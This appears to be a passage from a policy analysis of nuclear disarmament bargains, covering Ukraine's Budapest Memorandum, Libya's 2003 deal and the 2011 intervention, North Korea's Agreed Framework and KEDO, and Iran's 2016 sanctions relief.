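Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014, and Russia instigated fighting in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it launched a full invasion. These actions broke its promises in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force. President Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that the change of government in Kyiv had produced a new state to which Russia owed nothing. His foreign minister later maintained that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which contradicts the memorandum's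 text. Ukraine tried to use the memorandum's clause on consultations. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris in March 2014, but the Russian minister stayed away. In February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a fourth attempt to hold consultations.

The United States and Britain did not attack Ukraine, so they kept to the letter of the memorandum. They have also sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, though the memorandum did not oblige them to. Budjeryn notes that the signatories never specified what would follow a breach.

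In January 2014, Pifer called the Trilateral Statement a "win-win-win outcome" in Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. That judgement holds up for the fuel and the money, but Russia broke its security promises a few weeks later when it seized Crimea. Exchanging warheads for fuel in steps had protected Ukraine during the exchange, but the same method could not secure a promise not to invade, which has to be kept indefinitely. By June 1996 Ukraine had handed over all the warheads it could have withheld in response to a breach.

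### Whether the weapons would have protected Ukraine

Many Ukrainians have concluded that giving up the arsenal was a mistake, and Möser cites polls showing support for nuclear weapons. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in the Rada in the 1990s, argued then that Ukraine was safer with missiles it could not fire than with none. The war has given his side a strong argument, because Russia's nuclear threats helped keep Western troops out, which suggests that nuclear weapons do restrain opponents.

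Pifer and Budjeryn reply that if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons, it would have missed large-scale American and European aid, Western support for loans from the International Monetary Fund and its 1997 partnership with NATO, all while its economy was collapsing. They add that it would have had to build the weapons industry it lacked under Russian and American pressure. These are good reasons to doubt that Ukraine could have had a working deterrent by 2014, but they do not show that it got the best available terms. Pifer concedes that the talks might have gone very differently if Kyiv had seriously expected a Russian invasion, and Budjeryn found no widespread fear of one in the early 1990s.

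Money and assurances were only part of the reason Ukraine disarmed. In *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament*, a review of Budjeryn's book, Shaw (2023) draws the lesson that nuclear decisions have several causes. In Ukraine these included Chornobyl, the cost of maintaining the weapons and the fear of becoming an outcast. A country that had built its own bomb at great expense would have wanted more in return for giving it up.

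### Budapest in the arguments over guarantees for Ukraine

In December 2024, on the thirtieth anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine's foreign ministry said that after its experience with the memorandum it would accept no substitute for full NATO membership. A year later, with Washington opposed to membership, Zelensky offered to give up the bid in exchange for legally binding guarantees similar to NATO's mutual defence commitment. In January 2026 he said that the text of an American guarantee was ready and would go to Congress and the Rada for ratification. In 1993 American negotiators had refused to give Ukraine a commitment that would be put to a vote in Congress.

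A commitment's legal form only partly determines whether it deters an attack. Russia's invasion also violated two legally binding agreements, the UN Charter and a 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine. A ratified American guarantee would differ from the Budapest Memorandum mainly by committing the United States to act if Russia attacked again. Its value would still depend on whether Moscow believed the United States would fight.

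### Russian weapons return to Belarus

In 2013 Belarus complained that American sanctions broke the promise in the Budapest Memorandum not to use economic pressure. The American embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding and that the sanctions were a response to human rights abuses.

In February 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine began, a referendum removed the commitment to non-nuclear status from the Belarusian constitution. In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. Moscow says it keeps control of them and compares the arrangement to the American bombs stored in several NATO countries. On that basis, Russia and Belarus both say they are complying with the NPT.

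Lukashenko's government could host Russian nuclear weapons after the last Soviet warheads left Belarus in 1996 because the bargain of the 1990s had covered only those warheads. Nobody had paid Belarus to refuse Russian weapons in future, and after 1997 Washington had little aid left there to withhold. Ukraine and Kazakhstan have not hosted nuclear weapons since their last warheads left. Their relations with Moscow explain this better than the payments do, since Belarus received the same kind of payment but now depends on Russia for its security.

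## Staged sanctions relief and restored diplomatic relations in Libya

Libya, unlike Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, was an enemy of the United States when the bargaining began. American aircraft had bombed one of Muammar Qaddafi's homes in 1986, and for the next twelve years, in Pauly's account, the US government wanted him out of power. Before giving up his weapons programmes, Qaddafi had to judge whether it would leave him alone once he had disarmed.

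### Lockerbie first, then the weapons

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan intelligence agents and demanded that Libya surrender them, accept responsibility and compensate the families. The UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and air travel to and from the country in 1992, and the next year it froze some Libyan assets and banned exports of oil equipment to Libya. The victims' families became a powerful lobby in Washington. Their pressure led the first Bush administration to rebuff a Libyan approach in 1992 and produced a 1996 law that threatened penalties against foreign companies investing more than $40 million a year in Libyan oil.

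As long as the sanctions covered both terrorism and weapons, Libya could not be sure that conceding on one would bring relief. In August 1998 Britain and the United States separated the two issues. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects for trial in the Netherlands, but American sanctions would stay until it dealt with its weapons. Libya handed over the suspects on 5 April 1999, and the Security Council immediately suspended its sanctions.

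Secret talks with the United States began the next month. Libya offered to give up its chemical weapons, but American officials insisted that it settle with the Lockerbie families first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. Washington broke off the talks during the 2000 election campaign for fear of leaks and resumed them in October 2001. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion. The Security Council formally lifted its sanctions in September. The United States abstained from the vote and kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programmes.

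Libya was meanwhile expanding its nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who sold nuclear technology on the black market, between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Pauly argues that Libya did this because, although the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American threats more believable, nobody had yet convinced Qaddafi that he would be safe if he gave in.

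Qaddafi's officials were divided. Musa Kusa, the intelligence chief, wanted better relations with the West so that sanctions would end. Abdullah Senussi, Qaddafi's brother-in-law and head of military intelligence, opposed handing anything over. They argued in front of the American and British negotiators, as one of those present recalls in Manara Magazine's *Iran Is Drawing the Wrong Lesson from Libya's Experience* (2026). The weak economy strengthened Kusa's case. In 2003 unemployment was 25 percent, and Libya produced half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s.

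In early March 2003 Libyan officials told British intelligence that they were ready to discuss their weapons. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq, which began later that month. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* gives more weight to the burden of sanctions and the hope of foreign investment. Most observers shared that view, according to the Korea Economic Institute.

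### How Washington and London made the promise believable

American officials told the Libyans that the United States would remove its sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled its programmes. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam later said that his father suspected a trap in which the West would take his only deterrent and then refuse to restore relations. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact and other guarantees, but the Americans and British replied that Libya had to disarm first.

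The United States and Britain gave Libya personal assurances from senior figures. William Burns, the American diplomat who had led the talks from 2001, told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in overthrowing their government. Prime Minister Tony Blair sent a senior official to Tripoli with a letter promising a positive response if Libya disarmed. In October 2003 Qaddafi asked Stephen Kappes of the CIA whether the United States would keep its commitments, and Kappes answered that President George W. Bush was "a man of his word". A month later Kappes passed on a message from Bush expressing a personal desire for friendship.

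The two governments also kept the talks secret from people who might wreck them. Bush assigned the talks to the CIA and meant to hide them even from his secretaries of state and defence. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who had wanted Bush to include Libya in the "axis of evil", learned of the deal only after Libya announced it. Israel also learned of it only then. Had it known earlier, it might have demanded humiliating terms or bombed the nuclear sites.

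Libya also feared that a confession would give its enemies a reason to attack, so the negotiators showed the Libyans how much they already knew. In October 2003 Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Bolton planned a press conference, but the CIA stopped him, and intelligence officers instead showed the Libyans the evidence in private. Within two weeks Libya admitted a technical team, though it still claimed to want only nuclear power. In November Kappes gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of their nuclear programme. When the team returned in December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and surrendered its warhead designs.

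Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the ship had convinced his father that London and Washington were not looking for a pretext. By then Saif was the public face of reconciliation and had reason to flatter both governments. The seizure also put pressure on Libya, so its reassuring effect is hard to isolate. Pauly concedes there is less direct evidence that the Libyans noticed the efforts to keep Bolton and Israel out.

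On 13 December American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Qaddafi hesitated again, fearing that the United States would attack if he admitted to having banned weapons. In a half-hour phone call, Blair promised him that Britain and the United States would respond positively if he was explicit about the weapons and about getting rid of them. Libya made its announcement on 19 December.

These assurances depended heavily on two leaders. Blair left office in 2007 and Bush in January 2009.

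### What each side delivered

The table draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's chronology. The note on Condoleezza Rice's visit comes from NTI.

| Date | What Libya handed over, destroyed or accepted | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Renounces nuclear and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles; invites inspectors | Public welcome from Bush and Blair |
| January 2004 | Lets American aircraft remove 25 tonnes of documents and parts, including centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich; joins the Chemical Weapons Convention | |
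| February–March 2004 | Destroys more than 3,300 empty chemical bombs; gives up five Scud-C missiles; sends 13 kg of highly enriched uranium to Russia; signs an additional protocol | End of the US travel ban; permission for American companies to negotiate for their old holdings; visit by Burns, the most senior US official to come since 1969 |
| April 2004 | | End of the 1996 oil investment penalties for Libya; permission for most trade with the United States |
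| May–June 2004 | Submits its first declarations under the additional protocol | US liaison office in Tripoli |
| September–October 2004 | US officials call their verification "essentially complete" | End of the 1986 sanctions orders; access to frozen assets; direct flights; end of the EU arms embargo |
| May–July 2006 | Sends another 3 kg of highly enriched uranium to Russia | Full diplomatic relations; removal from the US terrorism list; security letter from Britain |
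| 2007 | Cancels its chemical weapons destruction contract with the United States | Nuclear cooperation agreement with France; election to the UN Security Council |
| 2008 | Pays $1.5 billion to settle American terrorism claims; satisfies the IAEA on its past nuclear work | First visit to the United States by a Libyan foreign minister since 1972; first visit to Libya by a US secretary of state since 1953 |

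Libya took most of the risk in the first three months. By late March 2004 the United States had removed Libya's warhead designs, uranium hexafluoride and, according to Arms Control Today, all of its longest-range missiles. Libya had received little beyond permission for Americans to visit and for companies to begin talks. The large economic rewards followed within nine months of the announcement. Washington still had to oppose international loans to Libya until the country came off the U.S. terrorism list in 2006, and restrictions on American arms sales lasted longer.

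From April 2004, American companies could again trade with Libya and invest there. The 1986 orders had barred all American exports to Libya and most imports from it, and Congress had lowered the threshold in the 1996 law to $20 million of oil investment a year. Besides the Lockerbie compensation, Libya paid $1.5 billion under the 2008 claims agreement, which also provided $300 million for Libyan claims over the 1986 air strikes.

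### Libya's complaints and the uranium it held back

In May 2005 an American official said that Libya had been "amply rewarded" for its decision. Libya came to disagree, and in June 2007 it cancelled its contract with the United States for destroying its chemical weapons. Bollfrass's *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement* reported that Libya cancelled because it objected to the contract's terms on liability, cost and ownership of the equipment.

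A more serious dispute came in November 2009, when Libya halted the shipment of its last highly enriched uranium to Russia. The 5.2 kilograms were in used fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2009 HEU shipment from Libya detailed* (2010). That was about a fifth of what one weapon needs, and Libya would have had to separate it from the used fuel first. The immediate worry was theft or a leak. The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal U.S.-Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010), citing leaked diplomatic cables, reported that American experts had seen only one armed guard at the site and that the embassy had warned the seven containers would begin to leak within three months.

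On 27 November Saif al-Islam told the American ambassador that Libya was "fed up". According to the embassy's account, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), he complained that Libya still could not buy American weapons and that American rules had blocked a purchase of Jordanian vehicles with American engines. Libya had received no regional nuclear medicine centre and no trade and investment agreement. It also had to pay to destroy its own chemical weapons, for which the plant alone would cost an estimated $25 million. He called it a "big insult" to his father that the surrendered centrifuges were in the United States rather than under IAEA control. According to Lewis's *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges*, American officials told him the next month that they had destroyed the centrifuges.

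Saif al-Islam also had his own position to protect, because he had backed the opening to the West and conservatives in Tripoli criticised the disarmament. "If something goes wrong, people will blame me," he said.

The ambassador blamed Libya for much of the delay. Its bureaucracy had for months held up the paperwork required for arms sales and its reply about the trade agreement, and it was slow to issue visas to American officials. In August Saif al-Islam himself had accompanied the convicted Lockerbie bomber home from a Scottish prison to a hero's welcome, which set relations back.

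Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telephoned the foreign minister, by then Musa Kusa, on 3 December to state commitment to the relationship. The uranium left for Russia on 21 December. The ambassador had already refused to tie the shipment to anything more than such a statement, so Libya gained attention by withholding the uranium but received none of the items on the list.

The United States had kept the core bargain of 2003, sanctions relief in return for disarmament. The two sides disagreed about the "far better" relations that Bush had said were possible, without specifying amounts or dates. Saif al-Islam understood these as something owed in exchange for the weapons, while the Americans saw them as cooperation that would grow or shrink with Libya's behaviour. Once its last weapons-usable uranium had been flown to Russia, Libya could no longer withhold it in a future dispute.

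### The intervention of 2011

Protests against Qaddafi in February 2011 grew into a civil war. On 17 March the Security Council authorised a no-fly zone and the use of force to protect civilians, and the United States and its NATO allies began an air campaign. President Obama said he acted to prevent a massacre in Benghazi, where Qaddafi had threatened to show "no mercy". Rebels captured and killed Qaddafi on 20 October.

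The United States had never given Libya a written promise not to attack. Its officials had said that they did not seek regime change, and Bush had announced that leaders who gave up weapons of mass destruction would find "an open path to better relations". Britain, however, had signed a Joint Letter on Peace and Security with Libya in June 2006, in which each country pledged not to use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence. Britain also promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. Neither the United States nor Britain had promised to defend Qaddafi against a rebellion or to stay out regardless of how he treated his own people.

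Pauly concludes that Britain broke a written commitment and the United States an unwritten one. Britain has a partial defence because its letter repeated the UN Charter's general ban on force, and the Charter allows the Security Council to authorise exceptions. But the Council had authorised the protection of civilians, not the overthrow of the government.

The disarmament bargain hardly came up when Obama and his advisers debated the intervention. Pauly compared several participants' memoirs and found that none of the senior officials who spoke appears to have mentioned the bargain. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that an attack would persuade countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The group then moved on to discuss the benefits of supporting democratic protests.

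Libya had not fully met its commitments either. It had destroyed only about 54 percent of its mustard gas when fighting halted the work in February 2011. That November, the new authorities reported two chemical weapons stockpiles that Qaddafi's government had never declared. This discovery came after the war and so cannot have been a reason for it.

Defenders of the intervention reply that it was a response to an uprising and was unrelated to the disarmament deal. The diplomat writing in Manara Magazine, who was the American ambassador to neighbouring Tunisia in 2011, attributes Qaddafi's fall to repression, corruption and economic mismanagement. He adds that chemical weapons did not save Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, which collapsed in December 2024.

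The accounts of the White House debate support this reply on motive, but motive matters less to the next government that receives an offer. Its leaders want to know whether they will be attacked after disarming, whatever the reason. Assad's fall does not answer that question, because Syrian rebels overthrew him without a NATO air campaign, and nuclear weapons deter foreign air forces better than they deter rebels. In the compliance inequality, the events of 2011 raised V for any ruler who fears both his own people and foreign intervention. An assurance limited to weapons does not address that fear, and few democratic governments could promise to overlook a massacre.

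Qaddafi probably would not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had refused the deal. Of the 10,000 advanced centrifuges he ordered, Libya had received two complete machines by 2000, and the IAEA reported no evidence that it had begun building a weapon. By late 2003 Western intelligence had also penetrated the network that supplied him.

### Libya in later negotiations

Bush and Blair wanted other governments to see Libya as an example to follow. Soon after the deal, Walsh argued in *The Libyan-North Korean Connection* that if the United States proved a reliable partner to Libya, North Korea might conclude that it could reach an agreement too.

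Iran's supreme leader at the time, Ali Khamenei, drew the opposite lesson in a 2011 sermon, mocking Qaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes an influential Iranian journalist who said that Libya's experience led Iran's leaders to decide that compromise with the West was unhelpful. Yet Khamenei's government accepted the 2015 nuclear deal only four years after Qaddafi's death. Libya's experience therefore did not prevent Iran from making a deal, although Iran, unlike Libya, kept some of its centrifuges.

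Disagreement over Libya's example came up again in April 2025, before new American talks with Iran. L'Orient Today's *Is the Libyan model applicable to Iran* (2025) reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said at the White House that he would welcome diplomacy that disarmed Iran completely, "as it was done in Libya", referring to the dismantling of 2004. Iran International's *Israel seeks Libya-style nuclear deal with Iran* (2025) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said the day before that Washington could only dream of such an agreement. Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, called Libya's agreement "an obvious deception", IranWire reported. The Iranians had the bombing of 2011 in mind.

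North Korea has cited the Libyan case more often. On 22 March 2011, days after the air strikes began, its foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" and said the United States had coaxed Libya with "sweet words" such as "guarantee of security", according to Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs* reports that after a later nuclear test, state media pointed to the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programmes halfway. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un said the world knew what the United States did after making other countries disarm. OPB's *North Korea’s Kim Jong Un ready to talk if U.S. drops* (2025) notes that he and his officials have repeatedly cited Iraq and Libya.

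It is harder to tell how much Libya changed North Korean policy, since North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the intervention. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the elite who still favoured negotiated disarmament would now keep quiet. That is plausible but outsiders cannot check it, though Kim Jong Un did meet President Trump in 2018 and 2019 to discuss trading denuclearisation for sanctions relief.

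By 2026 North Korea had a more recent example than Libya to cite. The day after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February, its foreign ministry said that countries paid a "dear price" for not resisting tyranny with adequate force, according to 38 North's *North Korea Steps Up Anti-US Rhetoric in Initial Response to Strikes* (2026). In March Kim told his parliament that events had proved him right to reject American "sweet talk" about giving up the arsenal, as CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision* reported. DW reported that in the same speech he again refused to disarm in exchange for security guarantees.

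## Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, was meant to take about a decade, whereas most of the exchange with Libya took less than a year. North Korea would stop making plutonium at once and dismantle its plants in stages, while foreign governments built it two nuclear power reactors. When the deal broke down eight years later, builders had only just poured the first foundations.

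### What each side promised

North Korea's programme centred on Yongbyon, where it had a 5-megawatt reactor that could produce up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. It was also building reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts, which would have raised the total to about thirty bombs' worth. Under the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), North Korea had one month to freeze all three reactors and the plant that separated plutonium from their used fuel. It also had to let inspectors watch the freeze, stay in the NPT and eventually dismantle everything. In return, the United States promised:

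- to arrange two light-water reactors with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003;
- to supply heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first reactor was finished;
- to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months;
- to open a liaison office, then an embassy, and to give formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.

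GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) estimated that a year's deliveries of heavy fuel oil would have met 45 percent of North Korea's need for it in 1996. Light-water reactors are less suited to weapons work and run on fuel that North Korea could not make itself.

The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, more than Washington was willing to pay. In March 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea therefore founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). South Korea offered 70 percent of the cost and Japan about $1 billion, as Aoki (2017) recounts in *KEDO*. The funding was a loan that North Korea was to repay over 20 years without interest, though some members doubted that it ever would.

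KEDO and North Korea signed a supply agreement in December 1995 that paired their steps.

| North Korea's step | Step by KEDO and its members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes its reactors and plutonium plant | Clinton gives a written assurance; fuel oil begins | Done, 1994–95 |
| Admits routine inspectors to sites outside the freeze | Founds KEDO and signs the supply agreement | Done, 1995–96 |
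| Complies fully with IAEA safeguards, including on its past plutonium production | Builds much of the first reactor, without its key nuclear parts | Not reached |
| Ships 8,000 used fuel rods abroad | Delivers the first reactor's nuclear parts | Not reached |
| Begins dismantling | Finishes the first reactor | Not reached |
| Finishes dismantling | Finishes the second reactor | Not reached |

### What arrived

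North Korea received nearly all the oil it was due, but often late. KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002) puts deliveries by the end of 2001 at 3.10 million tons; 3.15 million tons were due by that October. KEDO sent nothing in some months, and in October 1996 it sent more than a fifth of a year's supply, which North Korea's ports could hardly unload.

The United States had promised oil by the ton, but Congress and the other donors supplied fixed sums of money. A year's oil cost $43 million at the early 1999 price of about $86 a ton, and $81 million at the 2001 average of $162. In January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told Congress to expect the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, on the assumption that other countries would pay the rest. By July 1998 those countries had given only $52 million in total.

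That month, at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the chairman said that KEDO was $47 million in debt. It had delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons of fuel oil due by October. North Korea had begun maintenance work at its plutonium plant and warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences. American contributions then rose from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998 and $65 million in 1999, according to KEDO's accounts, and GAO found that shipments had become more regular.

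The reactors were much further behind. KEDO did not sign the $4.18 billion main construction contract until December 1999. According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, excavation for the buildings began in September 2001 and builders poured the foundations in August 2002, though the project was supposed to be complete in 2003.

Some of the delay came from the construction work, because KEDO had to level a mountain and build a port, roads and housing on a rural coast. Politics also slowed the project. None of KEDO's founders had diplomatic relations with North Korea, so KEDO and North Korea had to negotiate eight protocols, including one that let KEDO's identity cards serve as passports. Japan objected to an environmental report that used the Korean name for the sea between the two countries. In April 2000 North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over pay, and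 KEDO's contractor eventually brought in about 430 Uzbeks.

KEDO also had no solution to several problems that would have kept finished reactors from running. North Korea's electricity grid could not carry the output of even one reactor. An upgrade would have cost more than $1 billion, and no KEDO member wanted to pay for it. The suppliers wanted protection against claims after an accident, and the reactors' American technology required a nuclear cooperation agreement between Washington and Pyongyang.

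Sanctions relief cost little money, but it was also slow. In January 1995 Washington permitted telephone links and a few narrow kinds of trade. It kept most of its trade ban until June 2000, by which time it was also trying to stop North Korea's missile tests. The two governments never opened the liaison offices.

### The collapse

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. They reported that North Korea had admitted this, which it later denied. KEDO's board stopped oil shipments starting in December. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of that month, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003, withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and ended the project that May. North Korea tested its first bomb five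 months later.

KEDO's board blamed North Korea for failing to take the steps the supply agreement required. In 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), a former KEDO official says that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". Both accounts can be true, because North Korea had a secret programme and the administration had been sceptical of the deal since taking office in 2001.

### Lawrence's argument that the reactors were the commitment

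In *Normalization by Other Means*, an article in *International Security*, Christopher Lawrence (2020) of Georgetown University argues that the light-water reactors in the deal were valuable because North Korea could not fuel or run them without foreign help. He points out that North Korea knew this when it asked for them, although coal-fired or oil-fired power stations would have been cheaper and quicker to build and would have fitted its grid.

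He believes that both governments would have accepted normal relations and a North Korea without nuclear weapons. The obstacle was the commitment problem. Washington was talking to North Korea only because of the plutonium, so North Korea could expect American interest to fade once the plutonium plants were gone. Neither a written promise nor a gift that required little sacrifice from the giver would remove that fear.

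Reactors might have given each side something to lose. About 70 percent of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, so the builders commit their money early and recover it only if the reactor runs well for decades. Throughout that time, the operator needs enriched fuel, spare parts, safety advice and accident insurance from abroad. To make plutonium with the reactors, North Korea would have had to shut them down to remove the fuel. Satellites could have detected the shutdown, and suppliers could then have cut off new fuel. Construction would have raised p in the compliance inequality.

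Lawrence uses the same idea to explain why the negotiators fought so long over who would supply the reactors. North Korea wanted them from the United States and at first refused a South Korean design. The supplier's nationality would matter far more to a country trying to tie a particular government to the project than to one that only wanted electricity. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the reactors would have meant "the United States was hardwired in".

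On this view, Washington undermined the deal by passing the cost to its allies. Congress refused to fund the reactors, and members treated the project as a bribe. Because the United States had invested little, the Bush administration could abandon the project with little loss. Lawrence thinks North Korea anticipated this. Its enrichment work was dormant until 1997, four years after it proposed the reactor trade, and he interprets its purchases that year as a hedge against the deal's collapse.

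### Whether North Korea simply cheated

The older and simpler view is that North Korea took the oil and broke the deal. At a U.S. House hearing five years after the signing, critics said the United States had given North Korea more than $645 million in aid since 1995, including food, more than it gave any other country in East Asia. Two of the American officials Lawrence interviewed, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, said North Korean cheating was the only cause of the collapse.

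Lawrence's best evidence against this view is what North Korea gave up. In 1994 it had a nearly complete plutonium industry and only modest early research on centrifuges. Under the freeze, its two larger reactors decayed beyond repair, and it lost, by his estimate, more than 98 percent of the plutonium capacity it had been building. A government bent on getting a bomb would have been unlikely to sacrifice that capacity to buy time for an enrichment programme that barely existed.

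The deal is less strange for a government that feared attack. Without it, North Korea may have faced American air strikes or harsher sanctions in 1994, rather than a thriving plutonium industry. North Korea also kept what it needed to resume making plutonium: the intact 5-megawatt reactor and 8,000 used fuel rods, which Samore told Congress contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. It used both in 2003.

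Even if the enrichment programme was a hedge, it was incompatible with the Agreed Framework, which committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had agreed not to enrich uranium. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was a hedge or a plan to cheat, because both would involve secret purchases of centrifuge parts and they have no North Korean documents that could settle the question. The timing gives Lawrence some support, because in 1997 payments were in arrears and the reactors were unbuilt. But the programme continued after American funding more than doubled and the oil began to arrive more regularly.

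KEDO's end is also a rough test of whether spending money on a reactor commits a government to it. South Korea had lent the most and resisted termination longest, as Lawrence's theory would predict. The Southeast Missourian's *US partners agree to end North Korean light water reactor project* reported in 2005 that Washington had needed almost two years to overcome its partners' resistance. But Japan, the second-largest lender, sided with Washington early. Heavy spending seems to have delayed governments' withdrawal without preventing it, and nobody can say whether American spending would have had a stronger effect.

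The freeze held for eight years. Lawrence explains much better than his critics why North Korea wanted reactors and cared who built them. But his claim that completed reactors would have kept North Korea from building a bomb has never been tested. A government willing to endure sanctions and famine might also have accepted losing the reactors' electricity.

### When the reward takes years to build

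Ukraine could use each instalment of its reactor fuel even if no more arrived, but North Korea would get nothing from a reactor until it was finished. North Korea's freeze benefited Washington from the first month, whereas KEDO's main reward, the reactors, was still under construction in the eighth year. The oil was supposed to cover the gap. It was due every year until the first reactor ran, so each year of construction delay added another 500,000 tons to the oil owed. By 2000 this cost was one reason the Clinton administration considered replacing one reactor with a conventional power station, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service (2001).

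Elections can also threaten a nine-year project. The Agreed Framework was an executive agreement, so President Clinton did not need a Senate vote, but he needed Congress to approve money every year. Eighteen days after the signing, the Republicans, most of whom opposed the deal, won both houses of Congress. Two presidential elections would take place before the target date. A legislature that approves the full amount at the start, in the units promised, would remove part of this risk but lose its yearly chance to stop paying a country that breaks the terms.

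Stopping such a project is also expensive. South Korea has paid nearly 2 trillion won in interest on its reactor loans, more than the 1.37 trillion won it borrowed, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

### Later offers

North Korea kept asking for reactors. In 2005, during talks that also included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, one of its negotiators told American visitors, "No reactor, no deal." At the meeting that produced that September's joint statement, the American envoy announced that Washington wanted to close KEDO by the end of the year.

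Under the next, smaller bargain, the United States and other countries sent fuel oil from autumn 2007 while North Korea froze and began to disable its plutonium plants (Manyin and Nikitin, *Assistance to North Korea*, 2009). The talks stalled in late 2008 over how to verify what the North had declared, and North Korea tested a second bomb in May 2009.

In 2018 Kim Jong Un and President Trump agreed in Singapore to pursue denuclearisation and new relations. South Korea proposed linking its railways to China's and Russia's through the North, which would have tied the neighbours together much as the reactors might have done. Before Kim and Trump met again in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, and anonymous reports said that Washington might waive sanctions for projects like the railway link. Lawrence blames the summit's failure to produce a deal on the American demand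 for full denuclearisation before any relief. Other accounts stress that Kim wanted most of the UN's economic sanctions lifted in exchange for Yongbyon alone.

By then North Korea had tested six bombs, so an offer had to be worth more to it than a finished arsenal, rather than a half-built plutonium industry. Kim still refused to disarm in 2026, though he had said the previous September that he would talk if Washington dropped its demand that he do so. According to its website in August 2026, KEDO continued to exist only to settle the debts and legal claims left by the reactors.

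## How Iran's sanctions were lifted in 2016 and why trade fell short

On 16 January 2016 the UN, the EU and the United States ended or waived most of their nuclear-related sanctions on Iran. Governments could do this in a day, whereas the reactors promised to North Korea would have taken about a decade to build. But companies and banks still had to decide whether to do business with Iran. Iran's oil sales recovered within months, but most large Western banks stayed away and much of the investment Iran had hoped for never came.

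### What ended and what stayed

The main text of the nuclear deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), made sanctions relief depend on a report by inspectors that Iran had taken certain steps. Iran had to cut the number of centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, to 5,060. It also had to reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, at no more than 3.67 percent enrichment, and fill the core vessel of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

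In October 2015, following the timetable in the deal's *Annex V*, the EU adopted the repeal of its sanctions and the American president issued waivers, all to take effect once the IAEA confirmed Iran's steps. Iran therefore dismantled its equipment knowing that the legal documents granting relief already existed. The IAEA later reported that Iran kept to the deal's main limits until the United States withdrew in May 2018.

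| Issuer | January 2016 | Due later | No end date in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Ended seven resolutions, subject to snapback | End of limits on arms, missiles and sensitive goods, in stages up to October 2025 | |
| EU | Ended bans on banking, insurance, oil, gas, shipping and gold trade | End of remaining nuclear, missile and arms measures, by October 2023 | Human rights sanctions |
| United States | Revoked four presidential orders and part of a fifth; waived penalties set by statute; took hundreds of names off its blacklists | Request to Congress to repeal the waived penalties, by October 2023 | Trade embargo; sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights |

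The EU and the United States could have reached the 2023 stage earlier if the IAEA had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Even at that stage, the president had promised only to "seek" repeal, which Congress could refuse. The administration also promised to refrain from reimposing sanctions, but only "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", which left Congress free to reimpose them.

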